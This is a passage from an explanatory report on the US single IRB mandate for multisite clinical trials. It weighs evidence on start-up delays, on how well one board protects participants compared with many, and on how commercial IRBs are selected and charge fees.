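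Single review may do little for the early trials that are the plan's first priority, because these are often small, and it cannot speed up a trial at one hospital. HHS says early trials are also delayed because some boards wait to start their review until FDA has allowed the trial to proceed. It wants FDA to use a pilot program for first-in-human trials to explore ways of encouraging earlier reviews.

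In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*, Harpreet Singh, a former director of an oncology division at FDA, doubted that the agency could do much about the main delays, which she said occur at the trial sites. The IREx figures are consistent with her view, though they come mostly from studies run by academic institutions and not from company trials.

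FDA later opened the pilot to applications, with a deadline of 30 October 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* described the agency as still pursuing IRB reform. FDA had not issued a final rule on single review by early October 2026, so a company testing a drug at ten hospitals without federal money could still use one board for all of them or a separate board for each.

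## Has single review made multisite studies start sooner?

No one has reliably measured whether the single IRB mandate has made multisite studies start sooner. Researchers have compared sites that relied on a shared board with sites that used their own, mostly in trials the mandate didn't cover. The shared board usually approved a site faster. But a hospital with the board's approval may still be waiting for a contract, a budget or its own research office, so faster approval doesn't always bring an earlier start.

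These comparisons also measure different periods. Some researchers measure from when a site receives the protocol, others from when it applies to the board, and one team measured from when a company first contacted the hospital. The period may end at the board's approval, at activation (when the site has permission to enroll people) or when the first participant joins. Measuring from the application leaves out the time spent preparing it.

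### Did approval come sooner?

INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccine formulations, provided an early test of SMART IRB, the standard reliance agreement. Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model*, surveyed sites during the trial's first year. The 13 sites that relied on another board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days without reliance. But the 121-day figure comes from one site, which may have been slow for unrelated reasons.

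The gap had narrowed by the time the first participants joined, after an average of 126 days at the relying sites and 149 days at the other site. Vardeny and colleagues also looked at published averages of 103 days to approval at academic medical centers and 169 days to first enrollment. These come from other trials, so they are only a rough benchmark. Reliance cost more than the team had estimated for local review, and 47 percent of the people surveyed were satisfied or very satisfied with it.

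For *Outcomes of shared institutional review board*, Martin, Allman and colleagues (2023) surveyed 45 sites in a trial of blood pressure drugs for pregnant women with mild chronic hypertension. Seven sites had opted to share one center's board, and 38 had used their own. The median approval time was 41 days with the shared board and 56 days with separate boards. With only seven sites in one group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. If the two arrangements were equally fast, a gap at least as large would turn up about 42 percent of the time.

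The sites sharing a board also had to make fewer changes, a median of one against four, but chance could explain that too. The clear difference was in full-board meetings, which six of the seven didn't need and nearly all the other sites did. Single review ought to save time this way, because a board that has already reviewed the protocol has only the new site to consider.

The largest comparison covers about 2,000 North American sites in nine cardiovascular trials coordinated by the Duke Clinical Research Institute. The trials began enrolling between 2004 and 2012, well before the mandate. Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, measured time from when a site received the final protocol. Regulatory approval, which here included the paperwork for shipping the study drug, took a median of 78 days at sites using a central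 IRB and 165 days at sites using a local board. The median time to the first participant was 199 days with a central IRB and 287 with a local one, so the gap of nearly three months remained at enrollment.

This large difference appeared in both the earlier and the later trials, but nobody assigned sites to central or local boards at random. A private cardiology practice with no board of its own would probably use a central IRB, and it might also have fewer committees and a quicker contracts office than a university hospital. Between the earlier and later trials, the share of sites using a central IRB rose from 20 percent to 59 percent, while the median time for local approval grew from 161 days to 181. This may be because the sites with the simplest procedures switched to central IRBs first, which would raise the median for local approval even if no board had slowed down.

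Contracts also limit how much time a faster ethics board can save. About half the sites in the Duke trials signed their contracts before they had regulatory approval. Sites that got approval first waited a median of 46 more days for the contract, so a quicker ethics review alone wouldn't have opened them any earlier.

### Faster approval without an earlier start

*The efficiency of single institutional review board review* (Diamond, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2018) dealt with differences between hospitals by comparing trials at the same six sites in a reproductive medicine network. It used data from three current trials and two past ones. With a single IRB, the average time for the board's own review and approval fell from 66.7 days to 24.0, but the average time for the whole process rose from 111.2 days to 123.3.

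All six hospitals still required local approval of some components, often the wording of the consent form, and their requirements varied considerably. The single IRB also left conflict-of-interest reviews, staff changes and audits to the hospitals. Six sites is a small sample, and some protocols may have been harder to review than others. Still, a study that measured only the board's time would have reported a 43-day saving, even though overall approval at these hospitals had slowed down.

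*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) describes a company's trial of a patient monitor at four children's hospitals. Under a reliance arrangement, approval took 42 weeks for the first hospital and about four weeks for each later one. Local IRB processing at the same hospitals averaged 14 weeks. Hunter and colleagues conclude that reliance saves time once the first approval is in place.

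Averaged over all four hospitals, however, reliance took 13.5 weeks, almost the same as local processing. Hospitals had to do both, which added an average of 6.5 months. A hospital whose own board needs 14 weeks saves no time with a four-week approval if it must first wait 42 weeks for the lead hospital. Contracts took an average of 41 weeks and budgets 36, longer than either kind of review. Some of these steps overlapped, and an average of 64 weeks passed between the company's first contact with a hospital and the first participant.

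The University of Michigan's cancer center had better results with central boards. It had mostly used the university's own board for company-sponsored trials, but in 2021 it began using central boards more often to open studies sooner. *Commercial vs. Internal IRBs* (Sibilsky Enselman, Humfleet and Bashllari) compared 41 studies under central boards with 41 under the university's board, using data analyzed in May 2024. Start-up work through initial approval took 79 working days with central boards and 114 with the university's board. The median time to activation was 164 days with central boards and 240 with the university's.

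The center's staff had suspected that central boards made more work for them. Their time records showed 23 percent more effort per working day during start-up, and 30 percent more after approval, for studies that used a central board. Sibilsky Enselman and colleagues infer that 60 minutes of start-up work with the university's board would take 74 minutes with a central one. But if daily effort was 23 percent higher and start-up was 31 percent shorter, the total effort to start a study was about 15 percent lower. After approval, no obvious saving in days offsets the extra daily work.

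These are one hospital's experiences of joining studies, and they may be a poor guide to how soon the studies opened elsewhere. Some of the central boards may already have approved the same protocol for other hospitals. The hospital also chose which studies to send to a central board, and may have picked ones that were easier to open.

### Central review in Europe

In the European brain injury study, central approval took a median of 138 days and local approval took 50. This is weaker evidence against single review than it seems, because the central figure combines three systems. In five countries, including France and Sweden, one approval covered every hospital, and the median was 98 days. In the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, the other hospitals also made a brief check, mainly of whether the study was feasible there, and the median was 104 days. In four more countries, including Germany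 and Italy, other hospitals' boards reviewed the whole protocol again, and the median was 189 days, according to *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*.

Single national approval was much quicker than central approval followed by full local reviews, though slower than local approval alone. The local median comes from only ten hospitals. Two of them, in Serbia and Romania, got approval in one day, and leaving them out raises the median to about 60 days. One Spanish hospital waited 349 days.

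Each country had its own system, so the effect of central review is hard to separate from other differences between the countries. Researchers accounted for about two-thirds of the time to approval in Norway and Denmark, where they had to answer the boards' questions. In France, the board accounted for 95 percent of the time.

Central approval made timing predictable for the seven French hospitals, which all had approval after 98 days. In the United Kingdom, where each hospital added its own check, approval took between 58 and 535 days.

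### Why the savings shrink

In *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (2023), Green, Goodman and colleagues try to explain why single review was still causing problems four years after NIH began requiring it. The paper summarizes a half-day online workshop that SMART IRB's leaders held in March 2022. The 63 invited participants included people from research institutions, independent IRBs, funders and regulators. They gave expert opinions and didn't measure how common the problems were. Many of them ran ethics review offices, so their account of the burden on researchers is partly secondhand.

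They felt strongly that many relying hospitals reviewed too much. A relying hospital still has to make its own checks, and it often manages them through the same electronic system as its IRB applications. Some hospitals went further and reassessed the study against all the regulatory criteria for approval, even though they had handed that job to the single IRB. The investigator then had to submit the study to both the hospital and the single IRB.

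The same problem arose in a group of COVID-19 trials. Sites had to use a single IRB, but many also required local IRB reviews, resource assessments or separate approval of advertisements, according to *ACTIV trials*. Some local boards needed the single-IRB process explained to them. HHS issued a pandemic exception to single review in October 2020, too late to help with planning.

The leaders of ADAPTABLE, a trial of aspirin doses, had hoped that one board would review the protocol for all sites. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* describes how differing site policies and incomplete reliance agreements prevented this. Most sites instead relied on a board within their part of the research network, and some of them then also required their own administrative approval.

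Unfamiliar procedures also cause delays, because each single IRB has its own forms and deadlines. Green and colleagues point to the rule that researchers must report unexpected problems promptly. One institution may interpret "prompt" as 24 hours, another as five business days and a third as ten calendar days. SMART IRB has published recommendations for common procedures, but many institutions have been reluctant to adopt them.

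The lead investigator's team does much of the coordination, passing documents and questions between the single IRB and every site. A university team running its own study may have neither the staff nor the training for this, and a poor application can go back and forth several times. Some investigators don't know they need a single IRB, or assume their own university's board will serve as one. Workshop participants thought NIH had made this worse by no longer asking for a single-review plan in the grant application, which let investigators put off the planning. They suggested that institutions hire specialists to coordinate reviews for many studies, because any one study team does this too rarely to become good at it.

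A research network can spread some of this work over many studies. StrokeNet, which NIH funds to run stroke trials, has used the University of Cincinnati's IRB as its central board since its first study in 2014. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first 161 trial sites took a median of 27 days to sign the network's reliance agreement, which then covered later trials too. When StrokeNet began replacing the agreement in 2022, sites took an average of more than 100 days to approve the new one. Linke and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of urgency and out-of-date contact details. No old agreement expired before its replacement was ready.

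A busy central board can also become a bottleneck. StrokeNet added an independent IRB in 2020 to increase its capacity, partly because a public university can't quickly hire more staff. Linke and colleagues consider the Cincinnati board a success, but they don't compare StrokeNet's start-up times with those of similar trials reviewed by local boards.

Single review can save the least time when local boards are already quick. Green and colleagues write that most institutions typically finish an expedited review in under two weeks. For a simple, minimal-risk study, arranging for sites to rely on a single board may take more work than getting each local board's approval. Workshop participants wanted more exceptions for such studies, and for projects in which each site does something different. But Petersen's hypertension trial, which was also minimal risk, spent 27 months in review.

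The industry representatives in Corneli, Dombeck and colleagues' interviews (2021) were more enthusiastic than the workshop participants. One called speed "the first and foremost" benefit, because going to separate boards meant new questions and schedules each time. Another interviewee, whose institution aimed to open trials within 90 days, described start-up with a central board as "incredibly efficient". These are impressions, not measured times, but they needn't contradict the complaints at the workshop. A company running a 50-site trial may avoid dealing with 49 boards, while each hospital gains an unfamiliar board and keeps its own paperwork.

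### A ten-site example

Suppose ten hospitals join a study on the same day, and each can open once its ethics approval is complete. Under local review, the quickest board takes 20 days, the next takes 30, and so on up to 110 days for the slowest. Under single review, one board takes 60 days to approve the protocol, and each hospital then needs another 30 days to arrange to rely on that board and be approved by it as a site, so all ten open on day 90.

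| | Ten local reviews | One single review |
|---|---|---|
| First site opens | Day 20 | Day 90 |
| Average opening day | Day 65 | Day 90 |
| Last site opens | Day 110 | Day 90 |
| Participants by day 110, if each open site recruits one every ten days | 45 | 20 |

With single review, the last site opens 20 days sooner, but the average site opens 25 days later. The average matters more if each site can recruit as soon as it opens. In that case, the study with local reviews is 25 participants ahead by day 110. From then on, both versions recruit one participant a day across the ten sites, so the study with single review reaches its target 25 days later. If no site can start until all ten are ready, the study starts 20 days earlier with single review.

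The result depends heavily on the 30 days of work after the protocol's approval. If the hospitals did all of it while the board was reviewing the protocol, they could open on day 60, which is 5 days sooner than the local average and 50 days sooner than the slowest local board. If one hospital took 60 days to do this work, it would open on day 120, and even the last opening would be later than under local review. Such a delay is realistic, since sites on the IREx platform often took longer than that just to submit their applications.

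The example leaves out everything after opening day, including the time a single IRB can save when the protocol changes.

### Why the mandate's effect is hard to isolate

None of the American timing comparisons tests the mandate. The Duke trials, the reproductive medicine trials, the pregnancy trial and INVESTED all began before the mandate could apply to them, and it doesn't cover company-funded studies like the Michigan and children's hospital ones. In several comparisons, the sites chose whether to rely on another board. Hospitals that volunteer probably have willing staff and compatible procedures. A mandate also brings in hospitals that would rather have kept their own review, and they may repeat more of the work.

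The early results could also understate what single review can do now. Some came from people using a reliance system for the first time, and Vardeny and colleagues expected institutions to need time to learn to use it. SMART IRB has since grown to more than 1,300 institutions, according to Linke and colleagues, so a new study is less likely to need a new agreement for every site. Studies may still not start sooner, because hospitals' own reviews and contracts remain.

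Comparing studies from before and after the mandate would avoid the problem of volunteers but introduce others. The revised Common Rule made many other changes at about the same time, including expanding the exempt categories and altering the requirements for continuing review and consent, as *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field* describes. Exempting simple studies would leave boards with a harder mix, which could lengthen average review times even if no board slowed down. Less continuing review would free staff for new applications, which could shorten review times. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted research in the first months of the new requirement.

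Simple before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, as an earlier study at VA hospitals shows. The median time for a facility to approve the study fell from 255 days in the first phase of recruitment to 94 in the second, although the study had not switched to a single IRB. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* attributes the drop mainly to an experienced IRB specialist who had joined the coordinating center and organized the applications to 48 facilities. Approval by the hospitals' research and development committees had taken most of the time, and the IRBs had added two to four weeks. If the VA had introduced single review between the two phases, people might easily have attributed the 161-day reduction to it.

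People on both sides of the argument can therefore claim more than the evidence supports. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* rejects a claim that the revised Common Rule solved the problem of IRB delays, and cites Green and colleagues as concluding that single review often "shifted or even increased burden". But the paper by Green and colleagues reports only that many people in the field feel this has happened.

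NIH commissioned a framework for evaluating its single-IRB policy, but it is unclear whether anyone has done the evaluation. Green and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the resources and systems needed to test whether studies routinely started sooner were not yet in place. A useful evaluation would record when each site received the protocol, applied for approval, signed its contract, opened, and enrolled its first participant. It would also include sites that gave up before opening.

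## Does one review protect participants as well as many?

Faster approval is no improvement if the single board misses a danger that other boards would have caught. *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies* (Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies of central boards examined only efficiency, and that no published research had directly assessed the quality of their reviews. Much of the debate therefore depends on arguments about how boards behave and on the opinions of people who work for them.

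### Consistency and correctness

If one board reviews a study at ten hospitals, all ten follow the same protocol, apart from any local differences the board allows. But different boards can still set different requirements for similar studies. If two companies test similar drugs and use different boards, one board might require an extra blood test that the other doesn't think of, so patients in the two trials would get different protection. The genetic study that 31 boards rated anywhere from minimal to high risk suggests how much two boards can disagree.

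Neither kind of consistency makes a decision correct. Ten boards can all approve a misleading consent form, and a single board can impose one mistake on every site. In its advice to HHS, SACHRP (2023) accepted that boards can reach different decisions on the same protocol and both be justified, because they must weigh respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which matter equally and sometimes conflict. For example, one board might keep people with dementia out of a trial because they can't consent for themselves, while another might let them join with a relative's consent because a trial without them would reveal little about how to treat them.

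Such differences are harder to defend between patients in the same study. For *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* (2013), Flynn, Hahn and colleagues interviewed 25 people at six research institutions that didn't routinely use central boards. Many wanted to protect their own patients, whom one interviewee called "our friends and family". But some people, including the project's patient advocate, thought few if any local differences justified treating patients differently from site to site, and doing so might be unethical.

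### More chances to notice, or nobody responsible?

The main argument for many reviews is that any board can miss something. A second board may have a pharmacist who spots a dangerous drug interaction, or may read the protocol more carefully. Flynn and colleagues write that institutions resisted central boards partly because they feared missing important problems without redundant review. A hospital's own board may also know things about its patients and investigators that an outside board doesn't.

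Jerry Menikoff, then director of OHRP, replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that repeated reviews might leave participants less safe. As Hahn and colleagues summarize his argument, repeated reviews diffuse responsibility. A board that knows 49 others are reading the same protocol can assume that one of them will catch any serious flaw. If all 50 boards think this way, perhaps none will look closely.

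Boards also had little power to fix the flaws they did notice. *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (Getz, 2011) reports Menikoff's argument that a board with serious concerns about a study's design usually withdrew or was dropped by the sponsor, and the protocol stayed the same. The objection then protected patients at one hospital while the other sites carried on. Daniel Nelson, who directed the research ethics office at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, likewise says in Relias Media's *Central vs. local IRB for multisite research* that by the time a multisite protocol reached a local board, it was "essentially a take-it-or-leave-it proposition".

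Losing one site could also be less trouble than sending a changed protocol back to every other board, a burden HHS acknowledged in the Federal Register (2011).

A single board has more leverage, because its refusal stops the study everywhere unless the sponsor can find another board. It also can't leave the hard questions to other boards. These points make Menikoff's argument plausible, but they don't show how much less carefully boards read a protocol when others are reading it too. Warnings did sometimes spread under the old system. In the STAR-2 nursing study, boards' questions about supervisors led to a new consent procedure at every hospital.

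Menikoff made a stronger claim in July 2011, when he and Emanuel wrote in *Reforming the Regulations Governing Research with Human Subjects* that evidence suggested multiple reviews caused unjustified variation without better protecting participants. Both had been in the working group that drafted the government's proposal for single review. Researchers had documented plenty of variation, but variation alone doesn't show whether the extra reviews prevented harm.

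### A ten-site calculation

Suppose a protocol has a serious flaw and each of ten sites uses its own board. Each board independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent, so at least one board notices it about 97 percent of the time. But if each board can protect only its own site, the boards protect three of the ten sites on average.

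Now suppose one board reviews the study for all ten sites. Because it has more time and expertise, it has a 60 percent chance of noticing the flaw and protecting every site, and a 40 percent chance of protecting none.

| | Ten boards that don't share warnings | Ten boards whose warnings reach every site | One board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one board notices the flaw | 97% | 97% | 60% |
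| Average number of sites protected | 3 | 9.7 | 6 |
| Chance of protecting every site | Less than 0.001% | 97% | 60% |
| Chance of protecting no site | 3% | 3% | 40% |

If boards don't share warnings, the average participant is safer with the single board, but the single board is far more likely to leave everyone unprotected. If warnings always reach every site, ten boards do better on every measure. With these numbers, ten boards would protect as many sites on average as the single board if their warnings reached every site about 45 percent of the time.

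The single board does better than ten boards that don't share warnings only because it is assumed to be twice as likely as each of them to notice the flaw. If its chance were also 0.3, it would protect three sites on average, the same number as the ten boards. Menikoff's argument therefore holds only if having sole responsibility, or more time and expertise, makes the remaining board more careful.

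The 97 percent figure also depends on the boards being independent. In practice they follow the same regulations, recruit people with similar training, and read a protocol written by the same research team. Suppose all the boards miss the same half of serious flaws, and each has a 60 percent chance of catching any of the others. Each board still catches 30 percent of flaws overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten catches a given flaw falls from 97 percent to 50 percent.

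Some evidence suggests that review boards tend to overlook the same things. Lidz and colleagues studied 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88 percent of cases. But they did not compare risks with benefits in half the reviews, and they did not address ways to reduce risk in 21 percent of reviews of studies posing more than minimal risk. Panel members may have considered these questions before the meeting without raising them. If they did not, another board with the same habits would add little. A reviewer with different expertise might add more, regardless of how many boards review the study.

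More reviews also bring more needless demands. If ten sites each have their own board, and each board independently has a 10 percent chance of making a needless demand, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one site faces one. A single board for all ten sites has only a 10 percent chance of making such a demand, but would impose it on every site. On average, one site is affected in both cases.

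Getz describes a dozen boards reviewing a general brochure about taking part in clinical trials. All suggested changes, but only one rejected it, because it considered the word "hope" coercive. Getz chaired the organization that produced the brochure and thought it was outside the boards' jurisdiction. If the board that rejected it had been the only reviewer, its view would have prevailed everywhere.

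### What might a distant board miss?

Klitzman and colleagues interviewed 103 people at 20 boards that reviewed multisite studies for other institutions. Many thought people exaggerated the importance of local knowledge. One chair said that concerns about it were often a way of protecting turf, and that by now "everybody has the same Starbucks". Other interviewees gave examples of local facts that could matter:

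- A $100 payment is modest in the San Francisco Bay Area but might put undue pressure on poor people in Mississippi to enroll.
- An extra clinic visit may mean a subway ride in New York and a 90-minute drive in a rural area.
- A drug study with a special high-fat diet left fish off the menu, although many local participants were Catholics who didn't eat meat on Fridays.
- An investigator whose application looks perfect may have a history of cutting corners.

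A hospital can report most of these facts on a form, but people may not want to put information about investigators in writing. Flynn and colleagues found that some institutions worried that local information, such as an investigator's conflicts of interest, would become public. In Klitzman and colleagues' interviews, the chair of an independent board described medical centers phoning to warn, "Watch out for this guy!" A board that relies on such calls will presumably miss some problems. But an outside board needn't worry about hurting a colleague's feelings, and it may be harder for an influential investigator to pressure.

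The local-issues form that SMART IRB suggested at the time had only three questions, which covered state laws, community or cultural differences, and whether the age of majority was 18. None was about the investigator, although the surveys on the IREx platform cover staff qualifications and conflicts of interest.

The interviews may not reflect how the biggest commercial boards work, because none of the four largest for-profit boards took part. Three had initially agreed but refused after their ownership and leadership changed.

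HHS had argued in 2011 that the reviewing board could get local knowledge without a full local review. It wrote in the Federal Register that judging a study's scientific validity, risks and consent process generally didn't require a local board. If a study recruited a particularly vulnerable group, the local board could review just the issues that concerned that group. But HHS left foreign sites out of the proposal because an American board might struggle to judge conditions abroad.

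The argument therefore assumes that American sites are much more alike. But Eric Juengst, who directed a bioethics center at the University of North Carolina, pointed out in Relias Media's *NIH Policy on Review of Multicenter Studies* that sites serve people in different social and environmental conditions. He called the loss of local perspectives on recruiting, informing and respecting participants the main ethical concern about central review.

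Sites sometimes find fault with a single IRB's work. *Ethical, regulatory, and practical barriers to COVID-19 research* quotes an IRB professional whose institution thought a single IRB had failed to document everything its site needed for an expanded access protocol, which gives patients an unapproved treatment outside a trial. The institution carried out an extra review of the consent process. The account is too brief to show whether this protected patients or was the kind of duplication that single review is supposed to end.

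### What experts want from local review

A 2024 scoping review, which maps the literature on a subject, identified five purposes people had for reviewing local context: protecting local participants, complying with laws and policies, checking that a study is feasible, improving the research, and making decisions fairly (procedural justice). The relevant information fell into four groups: participants, investigators, institutions, and state and local laws.

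Some of the same researchers then tested how far experts agreed with this list. In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) used a modified Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of surveys and see the group's answers between rounds. The panel included research-protection officials, investigators, community representatives, and people from commercial and government boards. The researchers chose the academic officials from 30 of the best-funded centers in a federal research program, so smaller institutions may have been underrepresented.

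Twenty-one experts completed the first round in late 2023, rating possible goals, types of information and exceptions. In February 2024, 20 of them saw the distribution of ratings and a summary of the comments, then rated the remaining items again. Eighteen reviewed a draft report and answered a final survey that spring.

By the second round, 18 of the 20 agreed that local review should protect participants' rights and welfare, and 15 agreed that it should ensure compliance. Only 11 wanted it to assess feasibility, and only ten wanted it to improve the research. Procedural justice had dropped out after the first round for lack of support. When asked which goal mattered most, ten chose compliance, nine chose protecting participants and one chose feasibility. These priorities could lead to different systems, because a lawyer can check whether a consent form complies with state law but may not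 know whether patients will understand it.

Most of the experts thought reviewers should consider all four types of information, but they were less confident that existing procedures did this well. Sixteen of the 20 thought the procedures dealt adequately with state and local laws, 14 with institutions, 12 with investigators, and nine with participants. The experts were unsure which facts about participants a board should ask for, who should review the answers, and whether boards had enough staff to do it.

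They also disagreed about which studies should be exempt from single review. The researchers began with 13 types of study and dropped seven after the first round. Of the remaining six, only nonclinical research in which each site does something different won a majority, with 12 of 20 votes. Eight experts supported an exception for studies of unique ethnic or religious groups, and seven supported one for emergency research that can proceed without consent.

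In the final round, 11 of 18 panelists preferred to decide exceptions case by case, whereas OHRP has so far exempted whole classes of research. The panel was small, and if two of the 11 had switched, the vote would have tied. The votes are also opinions about what local review should do, so they can't show whether participants are safer with it.

### Why is protection so hard to measure?

The harm a board prevents can't be observed, because it never happens. A participant may come to no harm in a badly reviewed study, or suffer a serious side effect in a carefully reviewed one. SACHRP notes that a board's job is to make sure risks are acceptable, not to eliminate them. It adds that a board's effect is difficult to separate from other influences, such as better-trained investigators, without a randomized trial or something similar.

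A randomized trial comparing two kinds of review would have to be very large. If poor review doubled the rate of serious avoidable harm from one participant in 1,000 to two, the trial would need about 23,500 participants in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In practice it would need more, because one board's decision affects everyone in a study, so the outcomes of participants in the same study aren't independent.

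There are also no complete records to search. In 2011, Emanuel and Menikoff described a proposal for a central database of harmful events and unexpected problems in research, which could show where the risks were concentrated. Rosenfeld (2020) wrote in *Managing What You Can't Measure* that there was still no system that captured how often research harmed people. He thought that even with such a system, it would be hard to say which harms were the board's fault.

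Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of good review either. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness" found 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions. None defined either one explicitly enough for others to measure it. Studies often measured substitutes, such as whether a board had a conflict-of-interest policy or a clear procedure for submitting protocols.

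Speed is much easier to measure than protection. In *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020), Rosenfeld separates a board's administrative work, which one can time and check for errors, from its decisions, which one can assess only with some view of what good ethical judgment is. A board could improve on every administrative measure and still approve a dangerous study.

Single review may not have made it any easier to compare central and local review. The 2026 paper *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research*, about patients with traumatic brain injury, concludes that there isn't enough data to compare their quality. This comparison was only a small part of the paper's subject, so a more focused search might find more data.

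### What HHS's advisers recommended

In a 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, recommended work on how to measure IRBs' effectiveness. OHRP then asked SACHRP how to do this. In its answer, approved in October 2023, SACHRP used a definition of a good IRB from research by Lynch and colleagues. Under that definition, the members are trained and well supported, have the right expertise, and deliberate carefully about a study. They protect participants and help them understand the research, without placing needless burdens on investigators. SACHRP added that the board might also need to represent the communities it serves.

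The committee then considered ways to judge a board. Inspections were the most practical because the FDA, OHRP and other federal agencies already conduct them. But inspectors tend to check what is easy to verify, such as whether enough members attended a meeting or whether a consent form lacked a required element. SACHRP thought the FDA was unlikely to cite a board for approving a study whose risks outweighed its benefits.

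Training and accreditation are also easy to verify, but SACHRP called them surrogates for the outcomes that matter. An overworked board can make poor decisions even if all its members have passed an exam. Only a small percentage of boards go through accreditation or similar checks, and requiring them could close some small boards that can't afford them. Surveys of participants could show whether they understood what they had agreed to, though most people know little about the board that approved their study.

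SACHRP also considered judging whether a board's decisions were reasonable. An assessor could ask whether the board explained its decisions, consulted people who understood the subject, and treated similar studies alike unless it had a reason not to. This assesses a board's work more directly than counting certificates does, but SACHRP thought it would be very hard to measure consistently. It also warned that boards might concentrate on whatever the assessors measured, as schools may teach to a test.

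For the short term, SACHRP recommended more money for inspections, peer review and training, while acknowledging that these were only proxies for effectiveness. It also wanted HHS to bring together people affected by research and experts in evaluation, develop common definitions and new measuring tools, and fund research on how to assess boards.

The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) is trying to get more of that research done. On its University of Pennsylvania web page, it says researchers have studied the burdens of ethics review far more than its benefits. It wants them to evaluate the features that might make review effective and to compare approaches. It cites the NIH single-IRB policy as one reason to do so now.

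One approach GAO suggested is to give boards mock protocols. Flynn and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2013, to send a standard protocol to both an outside board and a local one and compare the results. If the protocol contained known flaws, researchers could estimate the unknown numbers in the ten-site calculation: how often each board noticed the flaws, how often boards missed the same ones, and how many needless demands they made.

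Boards may review mock protocols with extra care if they know they are being tested, and the test can include only flaws its designers thought of. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a flaw, which is difficult when reasonable boards can disagree. A single test of initial review also couldn't show how well a board responds when something goes wrong after a study has begun.

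## Who chooses and pays commercial IRBs, and how did two companies come to dominate?

A company that sponsors a drug trial can usually choose the IRB, and it pays for the review. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) draws on interviews with 11 independent boards, nearly all of them for-profit. Their customers were sponsors (mostly drug and device manufacturers) and individual investigators.

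Hospitals also have some say, because they can decline to join a trial. Some leave the decision to their researchers. The University of Illinois at Chicago's *IRB Fees* says that since 2010 researchers there have been able to send most company-sponsored trials to WCG, a large commercial IRB, instead of the university's own board. The company normally pays, whichever board reviews the trial. UNC-Chapel Hill's *UNC-CH IRB Fee Schedule* tells sponsors to pay outside boards directly.

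### What a ten-site trial costs

WCG and its main competitor, Advarra, charge separately for the protocol and for each site. The table applies the list prices in WCG IRB's *2026 Standard Fee Schedule* (2026) and Advarra's *2025 IRB Fee Schedule* (2025) to a ten-site trial that needs one annual renewal and one amendment.

| Service | WCG, 2026 | Advarra, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review of the protocol and one consent form | $1,994 | $1,755 |
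| Initial review of ten sites | $16,460 | $13,450 |
| One continuing review of the protocol and all sites | $18,454 | $15,205 |
| One amendment that changes the consent form | $10,560 | $8,100 |
| Closing the study | $4,162 | $3,860 |
| Total | $51,630 | $42,370 |

The prices are from different years, and large customers may pay less than the list price. The totals also leave out extras such as advertisements, translations and safety reports. A hospital that wants its own version of the consent form adds $548 to WCG's initial fee for that site.

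The first review of the protocol makes up only about 4 percent of either total. Most of the money comes from charges for individual sites. WCG's list price for starting a study is $3,640 with one site and $84,294 with 50, although the board has to assess the protocol only once.

Speed seems a more likely reason than price for companies to choose commercial boards. The University of Illinois at Chicago charges $2,900 for a full-board review of a company's study and lists WCG's initial review at $6,099. Advarra advertises that a new multisite protocol will reach a full-board review in four to five business days, and an added site in one or two. These figures exclude the time researchers spend answering the board's questions.

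Sponsors can also pay to speed up the paperwork. Advarra charges $460 per document and site for rush processing, which it says doesn't shorten the board's review. WCG sells a faster service called IRB+ but doesn't list the price.

### Does the board earn more if it approves the study?

WCG IRB's *Chapter 61 Fees* says the company charges the same fee whatever the board decides and bills only after the review. It also says fees don't influence the board's decisions, though a price list can't prove this.

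Even with a fixed fee, the company earns more from a study that goes ahead. At list prices, WCG would earn $1,994 if its board refused the ten-site protocol before reviewing any sites, but could earn $51,630 if the board approved it, and the sponsor might then bring it another trial. University boards that charge for renewals and amendments have a smaller version of the same incentive.

The board members who vote don't necessarily share in that income. In 1998 independent boards paid members by the meeting, by the hour, by the protocol or by some combination. Members earned no more for approving a protocol under any of these methods, though payment by the protocol rewarded them for reviewing more protocols.

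Five of the six organizations running independent IRBs in GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) bar people involved in business operations from serving on the board. Some forbid board members to own shares in the company or restrict what they can learn about its finances. GAO relied on the organizations' own accounts of these practices. Federal rules on conflicts of interest cover individual members but don't require an IRB to manage conflicts that affect the whole organization.

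### How universities pay for their boards

Members of hospital and university boards are mostly volunteers with other jobs, so they have less time for reviews. The institution pays for the office that supports them, often from the overhead portion of its grants. Many institutions also charge companies a fee for review. The Medical University of South Carolina's *IRB Submission and Closure Processes* lists an initial fee of $2,500 for a company's study, $100 for a faculty study without a sponsor, and no fee for students and trainees.

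A university still charges the company sponsoring a study when an outside board reviews it, because the university's research office still has work to do. West Virginia University's *Review and Administrative Fee Schedule for Industry-Sponsored Studies* set the initial fee from July 2026 at $3,400 for its own full-board review and $2,250 when an external IRB does the review. The company also pays the external IRB.

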